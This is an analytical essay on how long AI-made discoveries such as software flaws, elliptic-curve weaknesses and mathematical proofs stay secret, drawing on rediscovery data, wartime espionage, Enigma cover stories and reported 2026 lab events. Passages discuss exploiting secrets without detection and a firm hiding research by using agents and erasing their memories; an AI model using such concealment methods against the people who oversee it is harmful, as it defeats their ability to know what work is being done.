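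Rediscovery also slows over time. In Herr's data, people rediscovered 13.9 percent of Android flaws within 60 days, 20 percent within 90 days, and only slightly more within 120. If each remaining flaw kept the same chance of being rediscovered, 13.9 percent in 60 days would become about 60 percent in a year. Repairs account for some of the slowdown. Another likely reason is that when somebody publishes a new technique, many researchers turn to the same software, find the same flaws within weeks of one another, and then move on.

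### Flaws that AI found twice

By the spring of 2026, maintainers of free software were seeing many more duplicate reports of security flaws. On a public mailing list for such reports, one participant was tempted to assume that others could easily find any flaw found with a language model, and to stop keeping reports of these flaws private until they were fixed. Another, Jacob Bachmeyer, agreed and wrote that people should consider such flaws "already publicly known". Lang, a cryptography engineer at the software company Red Hat, replied that several independent groups using language models were reporting the same flaws before the agreed publication date (Lang, 2026).

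Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, said that maybe a third of the valid security bugs in Samba, a widely used file-sharing program, were reported more than once. He didn't say over what period. If it was the 90 days that finders traditionally allow for a fix, the half-life, or the time until half the bugs are found again, would be about five months. Bagnall also observed that invalid reports hardly ever matched, because each was wrong in a different way.

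A different calculation gives a similar answer. METR's count of OpenSSL vulnerabilities implies a rate in 2026 about eleven times that of 2025. If the number of hidden flaws was roughly the same in both years, each one was about eleven times as likely to be found in any given month. Dividing Herr's half-lives by eleven gives three to five months. Neither estimate is reliable, because Bagnall was guessing and this calculation relies on only six flaws from 2025.

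At least one participant in the same discussion disagreed. ROI AI (2026) had reported about a dozen flaws to one large project without anyone calling them duplicates. If a third of all reports were duplicates, the chance of finding none in twelve would be less than 1 percent. So the rate probably varies a lot between projects, or the project hadn't finished sorting its reports. ROI AI also thought duplicates were useful because they show a maintainer which flaws to repair first.

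The clearest case is a flaw in EDK II, the free code on which most server manufacturers base their firmware. Firmware is the software that starts a computer before its operating system loads. An attacker on the same network could use the flaw to get around Secure Boot, which is supposed to stop a computer from starting unapproved software. ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026) traces the error to April 2008. Google's AI flagged it in May 2026, and an unreleased Anthropic model found it in early September by reading the source code. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) describes the two finds as independent. As far as the public knows, the flaw went unnoticed for 18 years before the two companies found it within about four months of each other.

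Rediscovery is also a problem for defenders here, because firmware repairs are slow. According to Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026), the repair could take months to reach the machines that need it.

From January 2027, Anthropic will give software owners 30 days to repair a serious flaw before it publishes, and 45 days for other flaws, instead of 90 for both (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, attributes the change to the increased likelihood of rediscovery. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Anthropic's reasoning was that the old limit was based on the assumption that a flaw could stay private for quite a long time and that two researchers were unlikely to find the same one. Anthropic will negotiate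 longer periods for critical infrastructure and for flaws that require changes to a technical standard. Weak encryption usually requires such changes, so the flaws that are slowest to repair will still have to be kept secret for the longest time.

AI models at different companies have also begun to produce the same mathematical results at about the same time. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture that the time needed to solve certain puzzles must grow exponentially with the number of variables. A typical puzzle has many yes-or-no variables and a list of conditions, each involving three of them, and the task is to decide whether any set of answers satisfies every condition. Самойлова (2026), in *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени*, reports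 that the companies reached the result independently. Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, dates the core discovery to October 16. Keeping the discovery secret would have been useless, because Anthropic's algorithm beats brute force only on puzzles with more than 10^10000 variables.

The two results may not be exactly the same. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) points out that the theorem OpenAI verified by computer is weaker than the one it announced. The shared date may also make the discoveries look closer together than they were, because a company that hears a rival is about to announce a result has good reason to announce its own on the same day.

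Two AI discoveries are also not always independent. In September, a scientist at the University of Copenhagen said that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that a new enzyme finding by Claude matched the team's work, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). When scientists put unpublished work into a few companies' models, it is hard to tell a rediscovery from a leak.

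Like Ogburn and Thomas's list, all these cases also include only discoveries that were made more than once. People notice when two companies find the same 18-year-old flaw, but nobody counts the flaws that only one company found. This makes the duplicate rates from mailing lists better evidence, even though they are rough.

### Discoveries that wait for a good enough model

A constant yearly chance of rediscovery is a poor assumption for AI, though it is reasonable when many people of similar ability are searching more or less at random. If a discovery is out of reach for every AI model below a certain level of capability and fairly easy for every model above it, the secret is safe until a rival's model reaches that level, however hard the rival searches. After that, the secret lasts only until somebody asks such a model the right question.

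The lead time is then the capability gap plus the time the rival takes to look, minus the time the holder took to look. If a rival reaches the threshold *G* months after the holder does, and the two take *w*₂ and *w*₁ months to look once they are able to, the lead time is *G* + *w*₂ − *w*₁. A lab with the best model can therefore come second if it is slow to look. Google's and Anthropic's models probably became capable of finding the firmware flaw at about the same time, and Google looked first.

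The table gives the chance that a secret is still safe under three sets of assumptions. In the first, the chance of rediscovery is a constant 15 percent a year. In the other two, a rival reaches the threshold after three months. From then on, the secret's half-life is three months if many people are looking, or five years if hardly anyone is.

| Time since the discovery | Constant 15% a year | Threshold, many people looking | Threshold, hardly anybody looking |
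|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 months | 92% | 50% | 97% |
| 1 year | 85% | 13% | 90% |
| 2 years | 72% | 1% | 78% |

For the first three months, the threshold model gives a lower chance of rediscovery than the old model does. That could be misleading, since three months without any sign of rediscovery would not help the holder predict the next three.

The models differ even more for somebody who holds many secrets. At RAND's rate, an agency with 100 secret flaws loses about six in a year and can replace them. But if finding most of the 100 takes about the same level of capability, the agency might lose none until a rival trains a better AI model, and then lose most of them within weeks. A company with forty small secrets about training AI has the same problem, because a single event could expose them all.

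Real discoveries don't have perfectly sharp thresholds. A weaker model may find something with more attempts or with help from an expert, as when a researcher told Anthropic's model to stop giving up on AES and look for new ideas. But the firmware flaw is hard to explain with a constant rate of discovery. If a flaw has a 15 percent chance of being found each year, it has only about a 5 percent chance of going unfound for 18 years. Once it is found, the chance that someone else finds it within four months is also about 5 percent.

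### How far behind the rivals are

The capability gap between the leading American labs seems to be very small. The New York Times reported on December 7 that the unpublished weakness is in elliptic-curve cryptography, as several outsiders had guessed. 钛媒体's *Anthropic和OpenAI被曝发现椭圆曲线密码学漏洞* summarises the story, in which people familiar with the matter said that Anthropic found the weakness in October and OpenAI largely reproduced it in November. That is a lead of a few weeks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Identified, OpenAI Reproduced Elliptic-Curve Weakness* (2026) notes that no affected product or system has been identified.

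"Reproduced" could mean that OpenAI knew there was something to find. The companies' joint statement uses the word "separately", which is compatible with a rumour but not with one company giving the other its method. Axios quoted Sam Altman explaining why OpenAI had acted on the rumours about Anthropic's models: "We were curious if ours could do it too." OpenAI had a model capable of the Navier–Stokes proof, and the rumour cut the delay before OpenAI tried it to almost nothing.

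If the reported dates are right, Anthropic's pause in October did not stop OpenAI, its nearest rival, from making the same discovery the following month. Google may not have been far behind, since VandeHei reported that it had told the government of similar but lesser progress.

The gap with China is larger and much less certain. The 90-day figure that Geo News published came from an anonymous source who was complaining about the pause, and someone who wants the pause to end has a reason to choose a low number. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months.

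These figures allow a rough forecast of when another lab could find the elliptic-curve weakness. A lab 90 days behind Anthropic would become able to find it in January 2027, a lab seven months behind in May, and a lab 14 months behind in December. The two companies expect to finish replacing their own encryption by the middle of 2027, which might or might not be soon enough. The US government's deadlines of 2030 and 2031 are too late in all three cases.

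The forecast could be too pessimistic, because such comparisons normally use released models, while Anthropic and OpenAI both found the weaknesses with unreleased ones. If those unreleased models are six months ahead of the public ones, a lab three months behind the public models is nine months behind the unreleased ones. The gap in codebreaking may also differ from the general gap, because it depends on whether a lab has trained its models heavily on mathematics and employs people who can tell a promising idea from a mistake.

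The estimate could also be too optimistic. A Chinese lab may have unreleased models too. The time until someone looks has probably fallen close to zero for this secret, because every codebreaking agency now knows from the press that elliptic curves have a weakness that an AI can find.

### What makes a secret last

Rare data can keep a discovery out of reach of a better model. The Germans in 1941 could not have worked out by reasoning alone how many neutrons the Americans' graphite absorbed, because somebody had to make the graphite and measure it. A company with thousands of unpublished experiments on failed drugs can train a model to find patterns that a more capable model could not find without those results. Rivals can repeat the experiments, but only as fast as the chemistry allows. For discoveries like these, the old half-lives of several years may still be about right.

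A very high computing cost also delays rediscovery, though less over time. eNCA (2026) reported that the Navier–Stokes proof took OpenAI roughly 1,000 times as much computing as its earlier mathematical results. VandeHei's sources thought the labs could plausibly break encryption with enough computing power, so cost may be the main remaining obstacle. But better algorithms make the same search cheaper every year. If the cost falls to a third each year, a search that costs $10 million today will cost $1.1 million in two years and $370,000 in three. A high cost keeps universities and criminals from repeating the search for a while, but it hardly hinders a government that badly wants the answer.

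Discoveries may stay secret longest when they answer questions that nobody else is asking. Cocks needed half an hour to solve a problem that other mathematicians of his ability could have solved at any time in the previous century, if they had thought of the problem. A recent example concerns a set of elliptic curves that NIST standardised in 2000. The NSA supplied a long unexplained number, or seed, for each curve, and some cryptographers wondered whether it had chosen the seeds to produce curves it could break. The best explanation anyone had was that an NSA employee had made the seeds from a joke about giving two colleagues a raise, so people spent years testing possible jokes. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) gives the real answer, which Claude found in October: "It's just timestamps." The puzzle lasted 26 years, and for much of that time people were looking for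 the wrong kind of answer.

AI makes it easier to pursue unusual questions, since a lab can set an agent to work on something that no professor would risk a year on. So far, though, labs have mostly pointed their largest searches at the same famous problems and widely used software, and the duplicate discoveries have turned up there. They also all want to know how to train a better model for less money. Three labs separately found the same rule before one of them published it, which suggests that a secret answer to that question probably won't stay exclusive for long. This is mildly reassuring for people who fear a growing lead, because the secrets that would extend it are the ones rivals are searching for hardest.

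The holder may never find out that the lead time has ended. Anthropic and OpenAI could learn of each other's work on elliptic curves because both had reported to the same government. A lab in another country that made the same discovery would have no reason to tell them, and each side could believe for years that nobody else knew.

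## Can a discovery be kept secret while it is being used?

A rival can also learn a secret without making the discovery independently. A spy can steal all of it, or someone who knows it can give it away. Outsiders may also notice that experts have stopped publishing on a subject, or that somebody keeps succeeding more often than luck would explain, though those clues usually show only that there is a secret.

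### How the Soviet Union got the plutonium bomb

Klaus Fuchs was a German physicist and communist who had fled to Britain from the Nazis. In 1941 he joined the British atomic bomb project and soon offered its secrets to Soviet intelligence. Britain sent him to America in late 1943, and from August 1944 he worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the American bombs.

The laboratory had recently learned that it couldn't make a plutonium bomb by firing one piece of metal into another. Plutonium from a reactor gives off stray neutrons, which would start the chain reaction too early and blow the pieces apart. The solution was implosion, in which explosives surrounding a ball of plutonium squeeze it until it is dense enough to explode. Fuchs worked on the theory of implosion. On June 2, 1945, six weeks before the first test, he gave a Soviet courier in Santa Fe a written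 description of the bomb, including its main dimensions.

Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist at Los Alamos, also told the Soviets about implosion, and David Greenglass, a machinist, sketched the moulds for the explosives. Having several spies let the Soviets compare reports, which mattered because Lavrenty Beria, the secret police chief who ran the Soviet project, suspected that the Americans were planting false information. Soviet physicists rechecked much of the work themselves.

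The Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb on August 29, 1949, four years after the Americans tested theirs. The historian David Holloway judged in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the Soviets could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spies. If so, spying cut the American lead from about six or seven years to four.

To use the stolen bomb design, the Soviets needed plutonium, and to make plutonium they needed uranium, a reactor and a chemical plant. They were so short of uranium that, by their own account, the stocks they seized in Germany in 1945 saved them at least a year. Holloway estimates that the spies saved them two or three years. Someone who steals a method of attacking encryption may need only computers to use it, though possibly a great many.

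The Americans did not know how much of their lead they had lost. Three weeks after the Soviet test, a CIA report still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb. American scientists were then still confirming the test from radioactive dust.

### Thefts and leaks at AI companies

The known thefts from AI companies are less dramatic. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and copied details of its technology from employees' discussions. OpenAI told its staff but not the public. Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, copied more than a thousand confidential files about the company's AI chips and software while secretly working with Chinese companies. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

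The labs' security does not seem to have kept pace with what they now hold. After a leak in 2026 involving Claude Mythos, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* said that Anthropic's security did not appear "up to the task of safeguarding dangerous capabilities". In October, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI #192*, red teamers, who imitate attackers to test defences, used flaws in other companies' software to get into Anthropic's Slack, the messaging service its staff use for much of their work. He called it the scariest hack of that period and noted that OpenAI also relies on Slack.

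Break-ins to messaging systems are especially worrying for secret discoveries because the main idea of, say, an attack on encryption might fit into a few messages between colleagues. Fuchs could have memorized most of what mattered about implosion. An AI model, by contrast, is an enormous file, so a company has some chance of noticing when someone steals a copy.

These cases probably understate the problem, because the public hears only about thieves who were caught and testers who reported what they did. VandeHei pointed out that the government leaves the labs to handle their own security, even though officials fear Chinese theft.

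People can also give a secret away by accident. In November 2026 Anthropic briefed some cryptographers on its lattice results before publishing them. One of them, Charles Hoskinson, wanted to prove later that he had known, so he posted a hash, or fingerprint, of the main paper's title. A hash generally can't be reversed, but anyone can hash a guess and check whether it matches. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how Michael DeBono used two AI models, Gemini and Fable, to guess titles until one matched.

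The title was long and technical, but it used standard phrases in a predictable order. If it had ten parts with ten plausible versions of each, there would be ten billion candidates, which a single graphics card can check in seconds. Hoskinson, a cryptographer, could have prevented this by adding a long random number to the title before hashing it. An AI system helped to exploit the mistake. The leak revealed only a paper that Anthropic was about to publish, not the unpublished weaknesses.

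### Flyorov and the missing papers

In early 1942 the physicist Georgy Flyorov, then a lieutenant in the Soviet air force, visited the university library in Voronezh. Two years earlier he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without a neutron hitting them. They had reported this in the *Physical Review*, an American journal, and Flyorov wanted to see how foreign physicists had responded.

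None of them had. Flyorov then noticed no new papers on fission at all, and saw that the leading Western nuclear physicists had stopped publishing. He concluded that they were working in secret on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging him to start a Soviet project.

The physicists' self-censorship was noticeable because nearly 100 papers on fission had come out in 1939 alone. Breit's committee was still approving harmless papers for publication, but evidently too few to hide the drop.

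Historians disagree about how much the letter mattered. Soviet spies in Britain had been reporting on plans for a bomb since the autumn of 1941, and Stalin's government had several sources of information when it restarted uranium research in September 1942. Flyorov could infer from the silence that there was probably a project, but not how to build a bomb, for which the Soviets needed Fuchs.

### The missing cryptography of November 2026

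A similar gap appeared in AI research in the autumn of 2026, when AI was settling major questions in fields close to cryptography. On November 23, for example, Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs that VP and VNP are different. This conjecture from the 1970s says, roughly, that one function of a grid of numbers, the permanent, is far harder to compute than a similar-looking one, the determinant. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes these proofs and another result from the same day, a faster way to find the cheapest network connecting a set of points, whose main ideas also came from an AI model.

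On November 28, John D. Cook, a mathematical consultant, wrote in *Cryptography in the Age of AI* (2026) that cryptography was "conspicuously missing" from the areas with recent AI-assisted proofs. He took this as some evidence that the labs were withholding results too dangerous to publish, but also gave a reason to doubt it. Proving something that most mathematicians already believe, such as the Riemann hypothesis, does not break any encryption. An attack needs a new idea, and Cook thought finding one takes more creativity than settling a conjecture. A week later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they were withholding findings about encryption.

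Bayes' rule shows how far a silence like this should change someone's mind:

odds after the silence = odds before × *P*(silence if the lab is hiding something) / *P*(silence if it is not)

Suppose an outsider initially sees a 10 percent chance that a lab is hiding a result, or odds of 1 to 9. The chance that the lab publishes nothing in the field over the period is 80 percent if it is hiding a result and e^(−*m*) if it isn't, assuming that a lab with nothing to hide publishes at random, with an average of *m* papers over the period.

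| Papers expected if nothing is hidden | Chance of silence if nothing is hidden | Suspicion after the silence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 13% |
| 1 | 37% | 19% |
| 2 | 14% | 40% |
| 4 | 2% | 83% |

Silence can be strong evidence of a secret in a busy field, though it means almost nothing in a quiet one. But the table assumes that a lab with nothing to hide would be silent only through bad luck. If there is also a 20 percent chance that such a lab isn't working on cryptography, the last figure drops from 83 percent to 29 percent. Flyorov also had to consider an innocent explanation, since the war had moved many Western physicists to other work, such as radar.

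The gap Cook noticed was also incomplete. Anthropic had published its attacks on HAWK and a shortened AES in July. *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (Newsroom America, 2026) says Google DeepMind researchers had reported earlier in November that AI agents had found two weaknesses in systems using 1,024-bit RSA, an old version with short keys. Some papers may also have been missing because nobody was doing the research, since the NSA had asked the labs to pause, which Cook could not have known.

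Cook's reason for doubt affects the initial odds, before the silence is considered as evidence. It was a fair point, though the October algorithm that disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis had already shown that AI could find methods many experts thought impossible. The confirmation doesn't mean that Cook should have been more confident, since something with a 30 percent chance still happens three times in ten.

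A lab could avoid giving this clue by holding back every cryptography paper, dangerous or not, for, say, six months. Outsiders would then learn nothing from a gap in its publications. The lab would have to start the delays before it found anything dangerous, and would hold up a lot of harmless work.

Individuals find it harder to stay consistently silent. In the last week of November, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, posted that he was "virtually certain" Anthropic and OpenAI had "bombshells" relevant to codebreaking. He later explained that readers had asked him directly and he had refused to lie. He had answered questions on his blog as openly as he could for 21 years, so readers could have inferred almost as much from a sudden refusal to comment.

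### Acting on Enigma without giving it away

From 1940, British codebreakers at Bletchley Park read large numbers of German messages encrypted with Enigma, a machine whose rotating wheels changed the cipher with every letter typed. Acting on a message could reveal that the British had read it, and Germany could then change the machine. In February 1942 the German navy gave its Atlantic U-boats a version with a fourth wheel, and for about ten months Bletchley could read hardly any of their messages.

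The British therefore tried to give the Germans another explanation for each loss. Before attacking a supply convoy in the Mediterranean, they often sent a plane to fly where the ships' crews would see it. They also sent planes where they knew there were no ships, so that their own pilots wouldn't wonder why every flight found ships. By some accounts, once when there was no time for a flight, they radioed congratulations to an imaginary spy in Naples, using a cipher they expected the Germans to read.

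The British sometimes chose not to act on decoded messages. In June 1941, after the sinking of the battleship *Bismarck*, Enigma messages revealed the positions of German supply ships in the Atlantic. The Admiralty left two of them, the *Gedania* and the *Gonzenheim*, off its list of targets so that the losses would look less complete. British warships came across both by chance, and Germany lost them anyway. The German navy investigated and decided that Enigma was safe.

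A more famous story, that Churchill let the Luftwaffe bomb Coventry in November 1940 to protect the secret, is almost certainly false. The decrypted messages had not clearly identified Coventry as the target.

About 9,000 people worked at Bletchley Park by the end of the war. Most of the British public learned what they had done only in 1974, when Frederick Winterbotham, a former intelligence officer, published *The Ultra Secret*. Polish and French books had already told parts of the story, but few people in Britain noticed. The secret had also reached the Soviet Union, because John Cairncross, who worked at Bletchley in 1942 and 1943, gave it decrypted messages.

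### Why other explanations make a secret worth more

Bayes' rule also shows what the British gained from the flights. Suppose that each successful attack is *r* times as likely if Enigma is broken as it is if Enigma is safe. After *n* attacks, a German officer's odds that somebody has broken Enigma have grown by a factor of *r*^*n*. If the officer starts at 1 to 100 and changes the machine once the odds are even, the British can use the secret about ln 100 / ln *r* times. If each use is worth *b*, the secret is worth

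*b* × ln 100 / ln *r*

and this grows without limit as *r* approaches 1. Bombers that find a convoy with no warning might be twice as likely if the codes are broken, which allows between six and seven attacks. If the crew has just seen a reconnaissance plane, *r* might be only 1.1, which allows 48. A secret is therefore worth more when its effects have other plausible explanations.

Precautions can also reduce the benefit of each attack. If some ships turn back when they see the plane, so that each attack is worth a fifth less, 48 attacks are worth about as much as 38 without the flight. That is still nearly six times the value of the secret without precautions. Sparing a few ships likewise gives up some of the benefit now to keep the rest for longer.

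The real Germans trusted Enigma more than this officer does. Their experts thought it had far too many settings for anyone to search, so they looked for spies and better British radar. The formula also treats each attack as separate evidence, but if a plane appears before every attack, the enemy will eventually find that suspicious too.

The right amount of caution also depends on how soon someone else will make the discovery. A secret that will probably be worthless in three months isn't worth saving for 48 uses, and its holder may do better to use it as often as possible before then. If AI shortens the half-lives of secrets, it may make their holders less careful.

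The holders of a secret can also protect it so well that they hardly use it. American codebreakers identified Fuchs in 1949 from Soviet wartime telegrams that they had partly decrypted in a programme called Venona. Nobody wanted to reveal the decryption in court, so a British interrogator had to persuade Fuchs to confess, which he did in January 1950. Hall did not confess when the FBI questioned him, and prosecutors never charged him. The Soviet Union had already learned about the decryption from its agents, including the British intelligence officer Kim Philby, but the American government did not tell the public until 1995.

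### A private formula for pricing options

Some secrets need much less protection because their effects look ordinary. In 1967 Edward Thorp, an American mathematician famous for beating casinos at blackjack, worked out how to price warrants. A warrant is a company's promise to sell a share at a fixed price until a certain date. It is much like a call option, which other investors can sell. Existing formulas contained two rates that nobody knew how to estimate. By his own account, Thorp guessed that he could replace both with the interest rate on safe investments. He couldn't prove it, but he began to trade on the result, and in 1969 he helped start an investment fund that used it.

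Suppose a warrant sells for $10 and the formula gives a value of $8. The trader borrows a warrant and sells it, which is called a short sale, and buys half a share of the company. If the share rises by a dollar, the warrant might rise by 50 cents, so the trader loses 50 cents on the warrant and gains 50 cents on the half share. The trader adjusts the number of shares as prices change. If the formula is right, the gains and losses from small price movements roughly cancel out, and the trader keeps about $2 as the overpricing disappears.

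The person who buys the warrant sees only an ordinary sale. Someone who knew Thorp's fund was doing well could still credit luck or good judgement about companies, so *r* was close to 1 without any cover story. Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published the same formula in 1973, with a proof. Thorp had used it privately for about six years, but he didn't share in the credit. Scholes and Robert Merton won the Nobel prize for this work in 1997, after Black's death.

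Even this secret could be used only so much, because each time the fund sold an overpriced warrant, it pushed the price down a little towards the price the formula gave. If the fund had traded with enough money, it would have eliminated the mispricing it was profiting from, and other traders might have noticed that prices had started to follow a pattern.

AI companies can keep many discoveries similarly private while using them. AlphaEvolve found a scheduling rule that Google used in its data centres for over a year before announcing it. A lab that discovers a cheaper way to train models might sell a better model at a lower price, but competitors could think it had bought more chips or accepted lower profits.

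An attack on elliptic-curve cryptography could be nearly invisible or very conspicuous, depending on how it is used. A spy agency that decrypts messages it has already recorded leaves no trace until it acts on them. Acting on them could then reveal that it can read them, a risk the British also faced with Enigma. A thief who could work out Bitcoin users' private keys might empty a few wallets, and most people would assume that the owners had been careless. It would be much harder to explain the emptying of the wallets that people think belong to Bitcoin's inventor, which nobody has touched for more than a decade.

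### Could a company hide a large research programme?

An AI company that wanted to run a large secret programme would have to hide it from some of its own staff. Suppose each person who knows about it has a 2 percent chance of revealing it in any year. If ten people know, it has an 82 percent chance of staying secret for the year. With 50 people the chance is 36 percent, and with 500 it is practically zero. Bletchley Park kept its secret far better than this, but its staff were fighting a war, and most of them saw only a small part of the work.

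AI could reduce the number of people who need to know about a discovery. A few researchers can direct thousands of agents to do work that would otherwise require more employees, who might tell friends about it or take what they know to another job. The company can read everything the agents write and erase their memories. It would still need engineers to run the computers and security staff to monitor the records, though not all of them would have to know the purpose of the research.

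Hiding the computing would be easier. Satellite images can show how big a data centre is, but not whether a company is using it to answer customers' questions or to look for weaknesses in encryption. If a search on the scale of the Navier–Stokes work costs $5 million, a company that spends $10 billion a year on computing could run one every week for 2.6 percent of its budget. Training a secret frontier model would take a much larger share of the budget. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, which will require it to publish more about its finances. But accounts show total spending on research and computing, not what each group of agents was doing.

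The events of November 2026 are the best test so far. The secret "held for months", as VandeHei put it, counting from the first talks with the government in the summer. The elliptic-curve weakness itself stayed secret for less time. If Anthropic found it in October, as The New York Times reported, rumours were spreading in public within about eight weeks. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* lists vague social media posts by employees and researchers' claims to have seen the findings among the clues. *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that an Anthropic engineer also fed the speculation by sharing a link to an expert statement that "has not been published yet".

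Yet the rumours were wrong about the details. People confused the unpublished weaknesses with Anthropic's lattice papers, and the rumours came to focus on RSA. Germany's cybersecurity agency spent time examining claims that somebody had broken RSA with 2,048-bit keys. As far as anyone knows, no outsider has learned the actual method. So word of a large secret programme would probably get out within months, but the public might have only a garbled idea of what it had found. A programme run by ten people could stay secret much longer.

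Employees who want to give a more accurate warning have limited legal protection. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the demand after journalists reported it. A California law in force since January 2026 protects some frontier lab employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities. A 2016 federal law lets people reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime. But keeping a discovery secret is usually legal, so an employee who thinks the public should know about one may have no protection. If the government classifies the work, employees could be imprisoned for talking about it.

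An employee might also not be believed. Aaronson was a well-known expert with several sources, and he was right that the labs had important results. By his account, hundreds of people attacked him online, and one demanded that his university fire him. He could at least wait for the labs to confirm what he had said. An employee who revealed a programme that the company denied would need documents to prove it, and taking them could look like theft.

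## Can people understand or recover what a machine has found?

Someone who steals a discovery, or reads it in a journal, may not be able to do much with it. Knowing that a result is true, being able to use it, and understanding why it holds are different things. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before the pharmacologist John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain. AI can widen such gaps, because a model may produce a result that computers confirm the same day but specialists still struggle to follow weeks later.

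### A formula anyone can check

The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, is about functions that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition and multiplication. Suppose such a function is reversible close up, meaning that two different inputs near each other never give the same output. The conjecture says that it must then be reversible everywhere, so that two inputs far apart can't give the same output either. On July 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample that he had found with Claude Fable 5. Writing *u* for 1 + *xy*, it turns (*x*, *y*, *z*) into

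(*u*³*z* + *y*²*u*(4 + 3*xy*), *y* + 3*xu*²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*), 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*)

Anyone can check by hand that the function in the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0), so the input cannot be recovered from that output. The rest of the check is to calculate the Jacobian determinant, a combination of the function's rates of change. It is −2 everywhere, and because it is never zero, the function is reversible in a small region around each point. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) gives a computer-checked version dated the day of the announcement.

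Finding the formula was much harder. The mathematician Terence Tao explained why in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog, What's new. For a formula of this size, about 1,300 terms in the determinant have to vanish, but each of the function's three parts has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao thought a brute-force search was very unlikely to succeed.

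The formula came without an explanation. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Phuong, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, explained why it contains the terms it does but left the numbers in front of them as an open problem. Other mathematicians found a geometric explanation, which Tao retold in simpler terms the day after the announcement. It starts from multiplying a linear expression by a quadratic one to get a cubic. The cubic *x*³ − 6*x*² + 11*x* − 6, for example, equals (*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)(*x* − 3), and any of those three brackets could have been the linear expression. Three different inputs therefore give the same output, so the multiplication can't be reversed from the cubic alone. But if the two expressions change only slightly, the three roots hardly move and it stays clear which one came from the linear expression, so the multiplication can be reversed within a small range of inputs.

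Turning this into a counterexample requires cutting the problem down to three dimensions in a way that leaves ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao could show by calculation that one particular cut works, but he had no fully satisfying geometric reason for it. People had recovered most of the explanation from the answer alone within a day or so, partly because the answer fits on two lines.

### Seventeen million lines

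The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an extreme case of a machine result that is hard for people to understand. The hypothesis concerns where the zeta function equals zero, and it limits how far the number of primes below a given size can stray from a smooth estimate. Alpöge released the proof on November 20 as Lean code, with no paper. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, counts 175,187 files and about 17 million lines. According to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, a version in ordinary mathematical language existed but ran to about 60,000 pages. Alpöge acknowledged that he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it, and that he was not an expert in some of the areas where Claude had done the most.

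By contrast, one independent checking program got through the whole proof in under 28 minutes on the day of release, according to a log in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* by the MIT mathematician Sutherland (2026). The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Volunteers had confirmed that the Lean statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles, that it proves exactly that statement, and that several independent checkers accept it. Using several checkers was sensible because people had found a number of bugs in such programs during 2026. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes having just finished a checker that comes with a formal proof of its own reliability.

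For some purposes, people only need to know that the hypothesis is true. In 1976 the computer scientist Gary Miller described a fast test for prime numbers that always gives the right answer if a generalised form of the hypothesis holds. Alpöge and Claude proved the form that the test needs, so programmers can now rely on the test without reading the proof.

Understanding has come more slowly, though faster than the first version suggested. On November 25 Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. They also posted a 300,000-line edition intended to be easier to read, so a shorter proof is not always clearer. Nor does a long proof always mean that people don't understand the mathematics. Anthropic reported that Claude needed 13 million lines and 11 days to write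 a Lean proof of Fermat's last theorem, whose proof specialists have understood since the 1990s.

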